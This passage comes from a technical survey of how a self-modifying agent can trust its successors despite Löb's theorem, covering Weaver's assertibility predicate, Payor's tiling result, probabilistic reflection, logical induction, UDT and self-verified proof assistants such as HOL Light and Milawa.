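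For an agent, these limits undo most of the benefit. Suppose a parent and its successor both reason in one of Willard's theories, and the goal is to keep the pressure at or below 80. For extensions of PA, consistency is enough to trust the successor's proof that setting 12 is safe, because if the setting were unsafe, a calculation would show this and contradict the proof. But the parent would have to make this argument in its own theory, which may be unable to prove that the numbers in the calculation exist. The argument also uses the results of the proof and the calculation as lemmas to derive the contradiction, and the axiom about tableau proofs doesn't cover that. Removing the lemmas can make a proof so much longer that the theory can't prove the longer proof exists.

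The theories are also poorly suited to checking a successor's code. If a controller multiplies a flow rate by a time, a parent reasoning in one of these theories cannot prove in general that the multiplication gives a result. The designer cannot add this as a Π1 axiom, because "every two numbers have a product" is a Π2 sentence, and the theory has to omit it.

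## Changing what counts as permission to act

A designer can change the valve machine's instructions, rather than its theory, so that a weaker finding, such as □A, permits action. The machine then needs no new assumptions about its own soundness. Only the designer has to be confident that the weaker findings are good enough to act on.

### Accepting a proof that a proof exists

Participants at MIRI's December 2013 workshop discussed a simple suggestion by Weaver that if a proof of A permits an action, a proof of □A, □□A, and so on should permit it too. When T is Σ1-sound, a long enough proof search would also have permitted any action this rule permits. The rule also lets the machine use its helper's lemmas. If the helper has proved C, and the machine can prove C → A, then the machine can derive □A and act.

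A problem arises when the helper follows the same policy and reports a sentence after proving it with any number of boxes in front. The machine then knows only that some number of boxes is enough. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* points out that the machine could use the report if it included the number. A second helper that relied on a report of "A, 1584" could report "A, 1585". The number falls with each earlier report, back to a helper that actually proved A, and all of them can use the same theory.

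Successors raise the same problem. Suppose a successor may take action b after proving S(b) with at most five boxes in front. If a calculation determines what the successor does, the parent can prove B → OK with six boxes in front, so a parent with a limit of six can approve it. That successor can in turn approve a successor with a limit of four. All the agents keep the full strength of T, but the limit still falls by one with each successor until it reaches zero.

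Without a limit, each of the successor's actions may need a different number of boxes, and the parent cannot choose one number that covers them all. Letting the parent act on the sentence "for some k, A is provable with k boxes in front", or □\*A for short, again requires the Σ1-soundness of T. If the successor acts on □\*S(b), the parent learns only □□\*S(b). It would have to trust T's proof that a suitable k exists to conclude □\*S(b), which is a Σ1 sentence.

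A self-referential licence fails more badly. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula P for which T proves

P(b) ↔ (S(b) ∨ □P(b)).

T proves □P(b) → P(b) for every action b, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P(b) for every action, including opening the valve fully at peak pressure. T therefore proves P(b) even when S(b) holds at no depth of provability, although the definition seems to require that it hold at some depth.

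### Weaver's assertibility predicate

The simple suggestion also fails the tests that involve "each case is provable" and "A or A is provable". Weaver therefore adds a predicate △ to the theory T. The formula △A means "A is assertible", which is to say that some argument rationally compels us to accept A. The argument does not have to belong to any particular formal system. The resulting theory, T△, is T with axioms for △, and △ applies to every sentence of the enlarged language, including those that contain △.

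| Axiom | Informal reason |
|---|---|
| △(A ∧ B) ↔ (△A ∧ △B) | One argument can contain two others |
| △(A ∨ B) ↔ (△A ∨ △B) | A constructive proof of "A or B" proves A or proves B |
| ∃n △A(ṅ) → △∃n A(n) | A proof for one example proves that an example exists |
| ∀n △A(ṅ) ↔ △∀n A(n) | The arguments for all the cases can form one argument |
| △(A → B) → (△A → △B) | Arguments for A → B and for A combine into one for B |
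| A → △A | A proof must be recognisable as a proof, so a proof of A also shows that A has one |

The last axiom is called capture. One further axiom states that all the other axioms of T△ are assertible.

Provability in T does not behave like this. T proves R ∨ ¬R, where R is Rosser's sentence, but proves neither R nor ¬R. PA proves each instance of Goodstein's theorem but not the theorem itself. *The semantic conception of proof* (Weaver, 2011) justifies the fourth axiom by allowing arguments as large as any set, including infinitely long ones. An agent can't check an infinitely long argument line by line, so it has to establish △A by deriving it from the axioms.

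### Why "assertible implies true" is missing

The axioms do not include △A → A, which Weaver calls release. Although it seems that A must be true if an argument compels us to accept it, Weaver objects that release would guarantee that every compelling argument has a true conclusion, including arguments that use release. This is like adding to a theory the claim that the theory is consistent even with that claim added.

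A liar sentence shows that the circularity is harmful. Let L be a sentence for which T△ proves L ↔ ¬△L. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, derives a contradiction from release:

1. Release gives △L → L, and L implies ¬△L.
2. So △L implies its own negation, which proves ¬△L.
3. ¬△L is equivalent to L, so we have proved L.
4. L is therefore assertible, which contradicts step 2.

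The logic of △ in T△ is intuitionistic, so "△A or not △A" need not hold for every A. Weaver does not assume that every claim of assertibility is definitely true or false, because whether one argument is compelling may depend on whether another is, and vice versa. Classical logic still applies to sentences of ordinary arithmetic.

Classical logic would also permit any action whose licence was △A. Suppose L. Then ¬△L by definition and △L by capture, so L is refuted, and capture gives △¬L. If △L also holds, then △⊥. If △L fails, then L follows, which is impossible. A theory that assumed "△L or not △L" would therefore prove △⊥ and, since ⊥ implies everything, △A for every A.

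Without this assumption, T△ proves only ¬¬△⊥, which Weaver reads as "we cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible". In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) accepts this because nothing guarantees that the axioms we find compelling will remain consistent as we add more. But it is an odd thing for an agent to prove, because it refutes the claim that no contradiction is assertible. A designer who added that claim to T△ as an axiom would make the theory inconsistent.

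### A theory that proves its theorems assertible

T△ proves the single sentence "every theorem of T△ is assertible". In the rest of the discussion of Weaver's proposals, □ means provability in T△, so T△ proves □A → △A for every A.

The proof follows any derivation line by line. The derivation's axioms are assertible by the additional axiom, which is itself assertible by capture. The fourth and fifth axioms in the table show that any line inferred from assertible lines is also assertible. An agent with release could turn this into a proof that all its theorems are true, but T△ cannot remove the △.

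T△ also proves △Con(T△), though if it is consistent it does not prove Con(T△) itself. The argument Weaver used for the "each case is provable" test shows that T△ proves that every case of Con(T△) is provable. It follows in T△ that each case is assertible and, by the fourth axiom, that Con(T△) is assertible.

Weaver then changes the agent's instructions: whenever A licenses an action, △A licenses it too. This is enough to pass the tests of self-trust.

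| What the agent has proved | How it obtains a licence |
|---|---|
| A helper, or the agent itself, can prove A: □A | △A, by the theorem |
| Each case is provable: ∀n □A(ṅ) | ∀n △A(ṅ), then △∀n A(n) |
| A ∨ □A | △A ∨ △A, by capture and the theorem, which is △A |

Weaver also checks that the change does not allow too much. PA proves that if Con(PA) is provable in PA, then so is 0 = 1. Deleting "provable" from both places would leave the false sentence "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1". T△ does not allow this deletion, because □A → △A goes in only one direction and △A → △B cannot be turned into △(A → B).

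The last row of the table depends on capture. *On sequents of Σ formulas* (2017) proposes a related notion of assertibility, defined relative to a theory, that satisfies Weaver's other axioms but not full capture. An agent using this notion could not in general infer △A from A ∨ □A.

### The base theory has to be sound

Weaver proves that if T is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, T△ does not prove A, △A, △△A or A with any longer string of △s in front. The proof builds a collection of sentences to count as false in stages, starting with the false sentences of arithmetic and adding △B at the stage after any sentence B enters. Weaver checks that no axiom enters the collection and that inferences from sentences outside it never lead into it. An agent that follows the new instructions in a sound theory therefore takes an arithmetical sentence as permission to act only if that sentence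 is true.

The consistency of T△ is not enough to restrict what the agent may do. For example, let T be PA + ¬Con(PA). Any model of T becomes a model of T△ if △ holds of everything, so T△ is consistent. But T△ proves that PA proves a contradiction, so it proves □⊥, then △⊥, then △A for every A. The agent may therefore take any action, even if its original instructions mentioned only Π1 sentences.

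Σ1-soundness is not enough either. Let T be PA + "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence", which is Σ1-sound. T△ proves that some Σ1 sentence σ is false but provable in PA. Since σ is provable, △σ follows, and since σ is false, capture gives △¬σ. Together these give △⊥, which again permits every action. With the simple suggestion, by contrast, an agent that used this T and acted on Π1, Σ1 or Π2 licences would act only on true ones. A designer who wants an agent to pass the two harder tests with △ therefore has to be more confident about the base theory.

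### Weaver's scheme for successors

The new instructions let an agent use another machine's theorems, but approving a successor still adds a △. If the successor acts on △OK, the parent can derive only △△OK. Weaver handles this with infinitely many new constants κ1, κ2, κ3, … and the axioms κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1 and so on. Agent i may take action b after proving

Dᵢ(b) → "OK with κᵢ △s in front",

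where Dᵢ(b) means that agent i takes action b. Agent 1 also has to know that its successor will take some action. It can then approve the successor as follows:

1. If agent 1 installs agent 2, agent 2 takes some action b after proving D₂(b) → "OK with κ2 △s in front".
2. By the theorem, that implication is assertible.
3. By capture, D₂(b) is assertible.
4. So "OK with κ2 △s in front" is assertible, which puts κ2 + 1 = κ1 △s in front of OK.

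Every agent reasons in the same theory, and there is no last agent. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified, very large number, but an ordinary number can't be lowered by 1 forever. The theory is ω-inconsistent, because it proves κ1 ≠ 0, κ1 ≠ 1, κ1 ≠ 2 and so on, and also proves that some number equals κ1.

In the earlier example of an unknown deadline, a similar ω-inconsistency left every theorem of pure arithmetic true. That is also the case here, but the agents act on sentences that contain △, and for those the ω-inconsistency is fatal:

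1. The extended theory can verify that it proves κ1 ≠ n for every ordinary number n, so it proves ∀n □(κ1 ≠ ṅ).
2. By the theorem, ∀n △(κ1 ≠ ṅ).
3. Some number n equals κ1, and by capture △(κ1 = ṅ).
4. Together these give △⊥.

The theory then proves △OK, and capture lets it add further △s up to κ1. Every action therefore meets agent 1's requirement, even installing a controller that ignores proofs. The same argument applies to each later agent. Weaver assumes that versions of both theorems hold for the extended theory. The first makes the extended theory's theorems assertible and the second keeps △⊥ unprovable, but the second fails if the first holds.

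If there were only finitely many constants, each could stand for an ordinary number and the derivation would fail at its first step, but the chain of successors would also end. Weaver's constants decrease at each step, as Fallenstein suggested some quantity must, but never reach zero.

### The chocolate example

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a 2017 post by Vladimir Slepnev, uses a toy problem to compare several rules for accepting successors. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes to chocolate, every successor they accept does too, and so on. The programs compared all say yes to chocolate, so they differ only in which successors they accept.

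| X accepts Y if | Result |
|---|---|
| Never | X is a winner but can't have a successor |
| Y has the same source code as X | X is a winner but can't accept an improvement |
| T proves that Y is a winner | X does not accept itself |
| T proves "if X is a winner, so is Y" | X accepts every program |
| T proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | X accepts itself, and is a winner if T is sound |

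The rule that accepts only identical source code resembles CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls CliqueBot a poor citizen because it refuses to cooperate with programs that behave identically but are formatted differently.

The fourth rule is an attempt to use Löb's theorem as FairBot does. If X accepts Y, then by the definition of a winner, X can be a winner only if Y is. So T proves that if "X is a winner → Y is a winner" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves the implication for every Y, and X accepts even programs that refuse chocolate.

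The fifth rule fixes this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if T proves, for all n, that Y can't lose in n steps unless X can. The condition holds trivially when Y is X.

The proof that X is a winner is by induction on the number of steps. X says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If T is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. The same reasoning covers any larger number of steps. If the programs answer the chocolate question in a fixed time and accept successors by searching for proofs, the sentence T must prove is Π2, so Σ1-soundness is enough.

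### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's post *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to the rule "accept Y if T proves that Y is a winner". X follows this rule and says yes to chocolate, so X is a winner exactly when every program that T proves to be a winner really is one. X can accept itself only if T proves this claim. But the claim implies that T is consistent, because an inconsistent T would also prove that a program that refuses chocolate is a winner. A consistent T therefore can't prove the claim.

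Payor changes what X has to prove. A program is "good" if it says yes to chocolate and, for every successor Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is good. The definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", so the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a definition exists. A commenter worried that several definitions might fit this description and that agents using different ones would not trust each other, but withdrew the objection because all such definitions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

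Let the new program say yes to chocolate and accept Y if T proves that Y is good. Then the new program is good exactly when

for every Y, if T proves that Y is good, then T proves that Y is good.

This is trivially true, so T proves it, and the program accepts itself. The program also accepts every program that T proves to be a winner, and the old program that required such proofs. Payor notes that the idea is not new and links to a version from about 13 years earlier.

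The program has proved that its successor will provably say yes to chocolate, that the next one will provably provably say yes, and so on, with one more box for each handover. It has not proved that all its successors will say yes. The added boxes are iterated provability again, but nobody has to choose their number in advance, because each successor finds the next proof when it needs it.

We need soundness again to conclude that a good program is a winner. If a good program accepts Y, then T proves that Y is good, and we have to infer from this that Y is good before we can say anything about the program Y accepts. The designer makes this inference once for every link in the chain.

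With proof-searching programs like those above, "X is a winner" is Π1, while "X is good" is Π2. The old rule is therefore safe if T is consistent, but the new one needs Σ1-soundness. For example, let T be PA + ¬Con(PA), and let X be a program that says yes to chocolate but accepts a successor that refuses it. T proves that T proves everything, including that the bad successor is good. So T proves that X is good, and Payor's program accepts X, which the old rule would have rejected.

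The new rule also turns away some reasonable successors. Payor's example is a program that accepts Y after finding a proof that a proof exists that Y is good. To accept this program, T would have to prove, for every Y,

□□(Y is good) → □(Y is good).

If Y refuses chocolate, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥, which a Σ1-sound T can't prove, as we saw with the rule that infers A from □A. Yet the rejected program is harmless for such a T. Payor considers allowing any number of nested proofs but expects that to cause other difficulties. Payor also calls the result brittle because it relies on each successor searching for a suitable proof just before the next handover.

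The rule also depends on requiring every program to output yes itself. Suppose instead that only some program in the chain must eventually output yes, and call a program good if it outputs yes or hands over to a successor that T proves is good. Consider a program that always outputs no and hands over to a copy of itself. It is good exactly when T proves it is good, so by Löb's theorem T proves it is good. The program therefore counts as good even if T is sound, although no program in the chain ever outputs yes, as in the procrastination paradox.

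### Weakening the conditions behind Löb's theorem

Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* studies the obstacle in logics of knowledge and belief, where Kφ means the agent knows φ and Bφ means it believes φ. The standard logics have counterparts of D1, D2 and D3. The counterpart of D3, positive introspection, states that if an agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. If the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs. These logics also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent, and either assumption then leads to a contradiction.

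Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. Both keep Kφ → φ and the consistency of belief, and in both the agent believes whatever it knows. The first adds that an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. The second requires only that an agent that believes φ does not know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem can't be derived from the axioms of either logic.

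The agent can no longer reliably tell what it has concluded. It may believe that setting 12 is safe without believing that it believes this, so it might be unable to confirm to an operator that it has reached a decision. Ahrenbach considers this realistic, since people do not always know whether they know something.

But dropping positive introspection does not protect the knowledge operator from every self-referential sentence. One example is the sentence φ, "the agent does not know this sentence", for which φ ↔ ¬Kφ. Whatever the agent knows is true, so Kφ implies φ, which implies ¬Kφ. This proves ¬Kφ, and therefore φ. The agent knows whatever its logic proves, so Kφ also holds, which is a contradiction. This is Weaver's argument against release, and it does not use positive introspection. Both logics therefore become inconsistent if they include this sentence, although Ahrenbach argues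 that a logic for human-like agents should allow self-reference for knowledge as well as belief.

The argument does not apply to belief, because beliefs can be false. But if the agent also believes a general claim whenever it believes every instance of it, then the arithmetical version of its theory is ω-inconsistent, by a 1985 result of Vann McGee.

The valve machine cannot give up positive introspection, because its conclusions are the theorems of T, and D3 is a fact about proofs that T can prove.

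## Replacing proof with probability

Every rule so far has required the valve machine to find a proof before it acts. A designer could instead let it open the valve once it is 99% confident that opening is safe. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, the machine has to trust the successor's confidence rather than its proofs. Demski and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for this kind of reasoning.

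### Where Löb's theorem fails

A consistent theory cannot prove that it lacks a proof of A, but an agent can know that it lacks confidence in A. Suppose the agent gives A a probability of 0.5 and is certain that this probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It is also certain of the sentence "if I give A more than 0.99, A is true", because it knows the condition is false. Its probability for A stays at 0.5. By contrast, a theory T that proved the corresponding sentence □A → A would also prove A.

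Löb's derivation fails at D2, the condition that lets an agent combine two conclusions, because each inference can lose some confidence. If □A means "I assign A a probability above 0.99", the agent may assign 0.992 to both A and A → B but only 0.984 to B, so □B is false.

The parent now needs to know that when its successor gives an action a 99% chance of being safe, the action has about that chance, rather than that everything the successor concludes is true. An agent that wants to make this reliability assumption about itself must be able to reason about its own probabilities.

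### Knowing one's own probabilities approximately

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed how far such self-knowledge can go in a paper that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced. They consider a function P that gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. It must be coherent, which means that it gives probability 1 to whatever T proves, gives equivalent sentences the same probability, and satisfies P(A) = P(A ∧ B) + P(A ∧ ¬B). Their reflection principle is that for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

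if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(⌜A⌝) < b") = 1.

The system is therefore certain that its probability for A lies in any open interval that does contain it, however narrow. Conversely, if it gives any positive probability to "P(⌜A⌝) is between a and b, inclusive", then P(A) is in that range. This resembles soundness, but only for claims about the system's own probabilities.

The principle does not require the system to know the exact value. Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows why with the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%".

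- If P(W) were 0.2, the system would be certain that its probability for W is below 0.3. That is what W states, so P(W) would have to be 1.
- If P(W) were 0.4, the system would be certain that the probability is above 0.3, so P(W) would have to be 0.
- The same arguments exclude every value except 0.3.

The system is certain that its probability for W lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001. It gives a 30% chance that this probability is slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is 0.3 or slightly above. If it had to know that the value was exactly 0.3, it would be certain that W was false, and P(W) would be 0.

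*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* outlines the proof that such a P exists. The proof assigns to each coherent function Q the collection of coherent functions that give probability 1 to every true interval statement about Q. The required P is one that belongs to its own collection. The coherent functions form a compact, convex set, and each collection is convex and nonempty. Given these facts and a continuity condition, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a P exists. But the theorem gives no way to compute one, so a designer cannot build an agent from this proof.

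### What the system is wrong about

Replacing 30% with 100% gives the sentence C, "you assign this statement a probability below 1". If P(C) were below 1, the system would be certain that it was, and therefore certain of C, so P(C) must be 1. The system is then certain of C and also certain that it is not certain of C. So D1 fails if □A is read as "I give A probability 1", because the system can be certain of a sentence without being certain that it is certain of it.

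For each positive integer n, the reflection principle also makes the system certain that P(⌜C⌝) is above 1 − 1/n. But the system is also certain that P(⌜C⌝) is below 1, and any number below 1 is below 1 − 1/n for some n. The sentences it is certain of therefore form an ω-inconsistent theory. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses C to prove that every coherent P satisfying the principle gives probability zero to the standard models. The proof relies on countable additivity to combine infinitely many certainties into one. If we require only finite additivity, we can read P as a measure on standard models, but its certainties are still ω-inconsistent.

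This need not affect ordinary arithmetic. The false statements can all involve the added symbol for P, just as they could all involve c in the theory with axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on. Some P satisfies the principle and assigns probability 1 to every arithmetical truth. No program could compute such a P because, as *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains, arithmetic cannot define it, by Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

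The system also cannot be certain that it is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. If it were, it could follow the argument about C and become certain that P(⌜C⌝) = 1. That would refute C, contradicting the fact that P(⌜C⌝) is 1. So the designer can know that the principle holds in general, but the agent cannot use it as a general premise, much as a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

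An agent that satisfies the reflection principle may still choose badly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post describes an agent that can take $5 for certain or accept a bet that pays $10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if it is true. G states that the agent gives G less than a 10% chance, so P(G) is 0.1 and the bet is worth $9. The agent may still always take the $5. It gives probability 0 to accepting the bet, and the principle puts no limit on what it expects to happen if it does. It can therefore give G more than a 50% chance of being true if it accepts, which makes the $5 look better. As the button example showed, agents that use this logic can also put off a task forever.

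### Self-trust in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how a program can assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. The program, called a logical inductor, receives the theorems of T one after another and updates its probabilities each day. These probabilities act as prices in a market where a share in a statement A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader using a fast algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

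If the inductor will predictably raise its price for a share, a trader can buy now and sell later. To prevent this from happening again and again, the inductor has to learn to expect today what it expects to believe tomorrow. For successors, the most important consequence is the self-trust theorem, which states roughly that

P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) is at least about p.

Suppose the inductor now gives "setting 12 is safe" a probability of 40%. Its probability for the sentence, conditional on later giving it more than 95%, should still be at least about 95%. This doesn't require information about what will raise the probability. Similarly, the parent relied on its successor's proofs without seeing them, but here no axiom states that the later probabilities are reliable. The inductor learns to trust them because a trader could otherwise profit.

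The exact theorem replaces "more than p" with a condition that takes effect gradually as the later probability rises past p. This accommodates sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence is below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor should not adopt that probability, and the theorem lets it assign a very low one instead. Given only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor assigns roughly 0.5.

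The theorem guarantees self-trust only in the limit. It applies to an infinite sequence of sentences, one for each day, that a fast algorithm can write down. On day n the inductor may fall short of the required probability by an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the theorem does not bound the error on any particular day.

In 2018, researchers tried to use logical induction to show that an agent would approve of its own future choices. Their agent repeatedly chose between two actions, and its utility depended on the whole sequence of choices. They proved that it eventually expects to do at least as well by choosing for itself as by handing over a fixed number of steps, say 20, to another fast algorithm. But the proof needed severe restrictions:

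- **The other algorithm must act blindly.** It cannot respond to the environment or to the inductor's probabilities, because the inductor has to work out its actions in advance. This excludes a valve controller that reads a pressure gauge, and most successors worth building.
- The number of steps cannot grow. Trusting itself for 20 steps requires the agent to trust each step, and its trust in each becomes accurate only in the limit. If the number of steps increased over time, new errors could appear as fast as the old ones faded.
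- The agent must already judge its options well after a few steps that it would not normally take. The proof assumes this, but an agent gets little evidence about choices it never makes, and a rewrite of its own code is usually such a choice.

The agent's utility also had to depend only on what it did, which excludes environments that predict its choices and respond to the prediction.

The Alignment Research Center has suggested that heuristic estimators, algorithms that estimate quantities from informal arguments, may also be able to trust their own estimates.

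### Agents that do not want to modify themselves

Demski and colleagues define trust as follows: one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This definition does not involve proofs or accuracy, but it depends on a list of possible modifications. The two agents may be the same agent at different times.

Their theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent evaluates each choice using the probabilities it had before it made any observations, so it acts as it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In version 1.0, the agent chooses one action at a time, for the observation it has just made, whereas in version 1.1 it chooses a complete policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation.

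An agent using version 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button, forgets which one, and then chooses again, knowing this is the second time. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, red looks better this time too.

| Decision theory | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
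| UDT 1.1 | A policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces | The agent strictly prefers no self-modifying policy |
| UDT 1.0 | As above, and if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, so is each of its actions | The agent strictly prefers no self-modifying action |
| UDT 1.0 | Five assumptions about fairness, limited modifications and the agent's view of its own choices | The agent strictly prefers no self-modifying action |

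The proof of the first theorem is short. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and by assumption the two are equally good. But the agent chooses everything in one calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a realistic agent has to do new thinking in new situations.

The second theorem involves separate decisions, but its result depends almost entirely on its coordination assumption. Demski and colleagues object that the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". This comes close to assuming the conclusion, like giving a parent an axiom that every successor it might approve is safe.

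In the third theorem, the agent has to reason about how it will decide. For example, the valve machine could rewrite its code today so that it chooses setting 12 tomorrow. The theorem allows a modification to change only one later choice, and that choice cannot itself be a modification.

1. A fairness assumption makes this rewrite worth the same as leaving the code alone, given that the machine will choose setting 12 anyway.
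2. That is worth no more than the best available combination of an unmodified action today and a setting tomorrow.
3. The machine expects to do at least this well if tomorrow's setting is whichever one belongs to the best combination.
4. It expects its own calculation tomorrow to pick that setting.
5. It already knows that it will follow that calculation, so leaving the code alone is worth at least as much as the rewrite.

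Step 5 corresponds to the proof-based parent's knowledge of its successor's code. Steps 3 and 4 take over the role of soundness, because they let the machine infer how good tomorrow's choice will be from how it will be made. Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption behind step 3 is strong. The machine need not know which setting it will choose, but it must not underestimate how good the choice will be. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move.

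All three theorems use the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. A machine that wrongly believes high pressure is harmless can satisfy every assumption, keep its code unchanged and still burst the pipe. When a parent proved that an action was safe, the soundness of T also ruled out such errors. The theorems allow an agent to modify itself when it is indifferent, because they exclude only a strict preference for doing so.

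Demski and colleagues want to extend the results to agents that have not worked out all the consequences of what they know. They would start from logical induction, but an inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem for a theory in which agents should rely on their earliest beliefs.

### Acting before the limit

An agent that uses logical induction still depends on the soundness of T, because the probability it assigns to each theorem of T approaches 1. If T is PA + ¬Con(PA), the agent becomes ever more confident that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will halt. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the agent also learns to expect no contradiction within any length limit that a program can calculate from the day's number.

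Even if T is sound, high confidence is not as good as a proof. PA does not prove that the program halts, but a logical inductor that uses PA assigns "the program halts" a probability that converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The theorems don't guarantee that this probability stays below 99%, so a valve machine with a 99% threshold might connect the relief pump to the program and wait forever, even though PA is Σ1-sound. Adding a deadline helps here too, since the probability that the program halts within any computable number of steps approaches zero.

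The agent also must know when its probabilities have become reliable enough to use. The claim "from some day on, the error in my self-trust is below 1%" is Σ2. If a designer could name the day, the claim would become Π1, as with the program that eventually stops making errors. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem of T and every margin of error, a day after which the inductor's probability stays within that margin of 1. Such a program would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable in T, which no program can do. We would search for a proof and also for a day on which the probability was too low for a theorem. One search would always succeed, because the probability of a sentence that T does not prove converges to a value below 1.

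Guarantees in the limit also allow any finite number of mistakes, however serious. If the valve machine installs a dangerous controller on day 400 and cannot remove it, perfect self-trust from day 401 on does not undo the mistake.

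## Proof checkers verified in their own logic

A parent that approves a successor relies on two claims, one about code and one about logic: the successor acts only on valid proofs, and what those proofs establish is true. People who use proof assistants rely on the same two claims. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a statement as a theorem only after checking a proof of it. It can accept a false statement because its code has a bug or because its logic is unsound.

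Researchers have verified several proof assistants using the assistants' own logic or a closely related one. This work can find bugs, but by Gödel's second theorem a consistent logic can't prove its own consistency, so each project either proves a weaker result or makes a stronger assumption.

### HOL Light

HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Only its kernel, about 400 lines of OCaml, can create theorems. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) verifies a detailed model of that kernel.

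Earlier versions of HOL had both kinds of error. One early rule for defining constants was faulty, and some of the code failed to rename variables when it should have. For example, suppose a function takes a truth value called x and returns a different variable, also called x, whose type is unspecified. If the kernel sets that type to "truth value" without renaming either variable, the two become the same variable, and a function that ignored its input now returns it.

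Harrison used HOL Light to prove two results close to the consistency of HOL:

- HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent. This needs no extra axiom, because every type in the weaker logic can be finite, and full HOL has an infinite set with room for all of them.
- Full HOL is consistent, given a new axiom. HOL has types for the natural numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets and so on, each larger than the last, and it can't prove that any one set is larger than all of them. The axiom supplies such a set. Ordinary set theory, ZF, already proves that one exists.

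The result is useful even though it covers only the weaker logic, because almost all the bugs in HOL implementations had involved renaming, and those bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

A bug in HOL Light could in principle have made it accept an incorrect proof of its own correctness. Harrison thinks a bug that nobody had noticed elsewhere is unlikely to have affected this particular proof, and points out that Isabelle/HOL, which is organised differently, can recheck HOL Light's proofs. A more practical worry is that the verification did not cover the rules for definitions, where one of the past errors had been, and modelled OCaml only approximately.

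*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, added the definitions and proved in HOL4, a related proof assistant, that every theorem of HOL is true in every model of its axioms. The proof assumes a universe of sets that satisfies some standard axioms, and HOL can construct one. Kumar and colleagues call this result soundness, but it is weaker than the soundness of an arithmetical theory, since it holds trivially for inconsistent axioms, which have no models. To prove that full HOL is consistent, they also had to assume that the universe contains an infinite set. HOL cannot construct a universe that meets both assumptions.

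Kumar and colleagues then wrote the kernel's functions in HOL4 and proved that the functions follow the rules of HOL. An automatic translator turned the functions into a program in the language CakeML and produced a proof that the program matches them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the prover might one day check its own correctness proof, but they admit that a broken prover might accept a wrong proof.

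### Milawa

The Milawa prover lets its user replace the entire proof checker. The user must first give the current checker a proof that the new one accepts only statements the current one can already prove. If □′A means that the new checker accepts A, and □A means that A is provable under the current one, the requirement is □′A → □A for every A. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the user from proving this, because the conclusion is □A rather than A.

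The new checker can therefore be faster than the old one but can't prove anything more. Relying on the new checker also requires Σ1-soundness, as does using the rule that infers A from □A.

Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis proved in HOL4 that the machine code running Milawa prints only true theorems. Kumar and colleagues explain that the proof required no extra axiom because Milawa's first-order logic is weaker than HOL. Someone who doubts Milawa's logic can rely on this proof only if they trust HOL.

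### From "HOL proves A" to A

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) wanted a theorem of HOL that a parent could use to approve a successor, which requires inferring A from "HOL proves A". They distinguish outer HOL, the logic they reason in, from inner HOL, the copy they reason about. Here □A means that inner HOL proves A.

The earlier work by Kumar and colleagues shows that if □A holds, A is true in every model of inner HOL. But a model consists of sets. If A is "setting 12 is safe", the result concerns the sets that stand for settings and safety in the model, and outer HOL still has to connect them with the real settings. Fallenstein and Kumar do this as follows:

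1. Choose a function that represents each object of outer HOL by a set, with different sets for different objects.
2. Build a model in which every defined term has its outer meaning, by going through the definitions in order. In this model, for example, the successor function takes the set for 3 to the set for 4.
3. Work through A from its smallest parts upwards, proving for each part that the model assigns it the set that represents its actual value. For the whole sentence, this shows that A is true in the model exactly when A is true.
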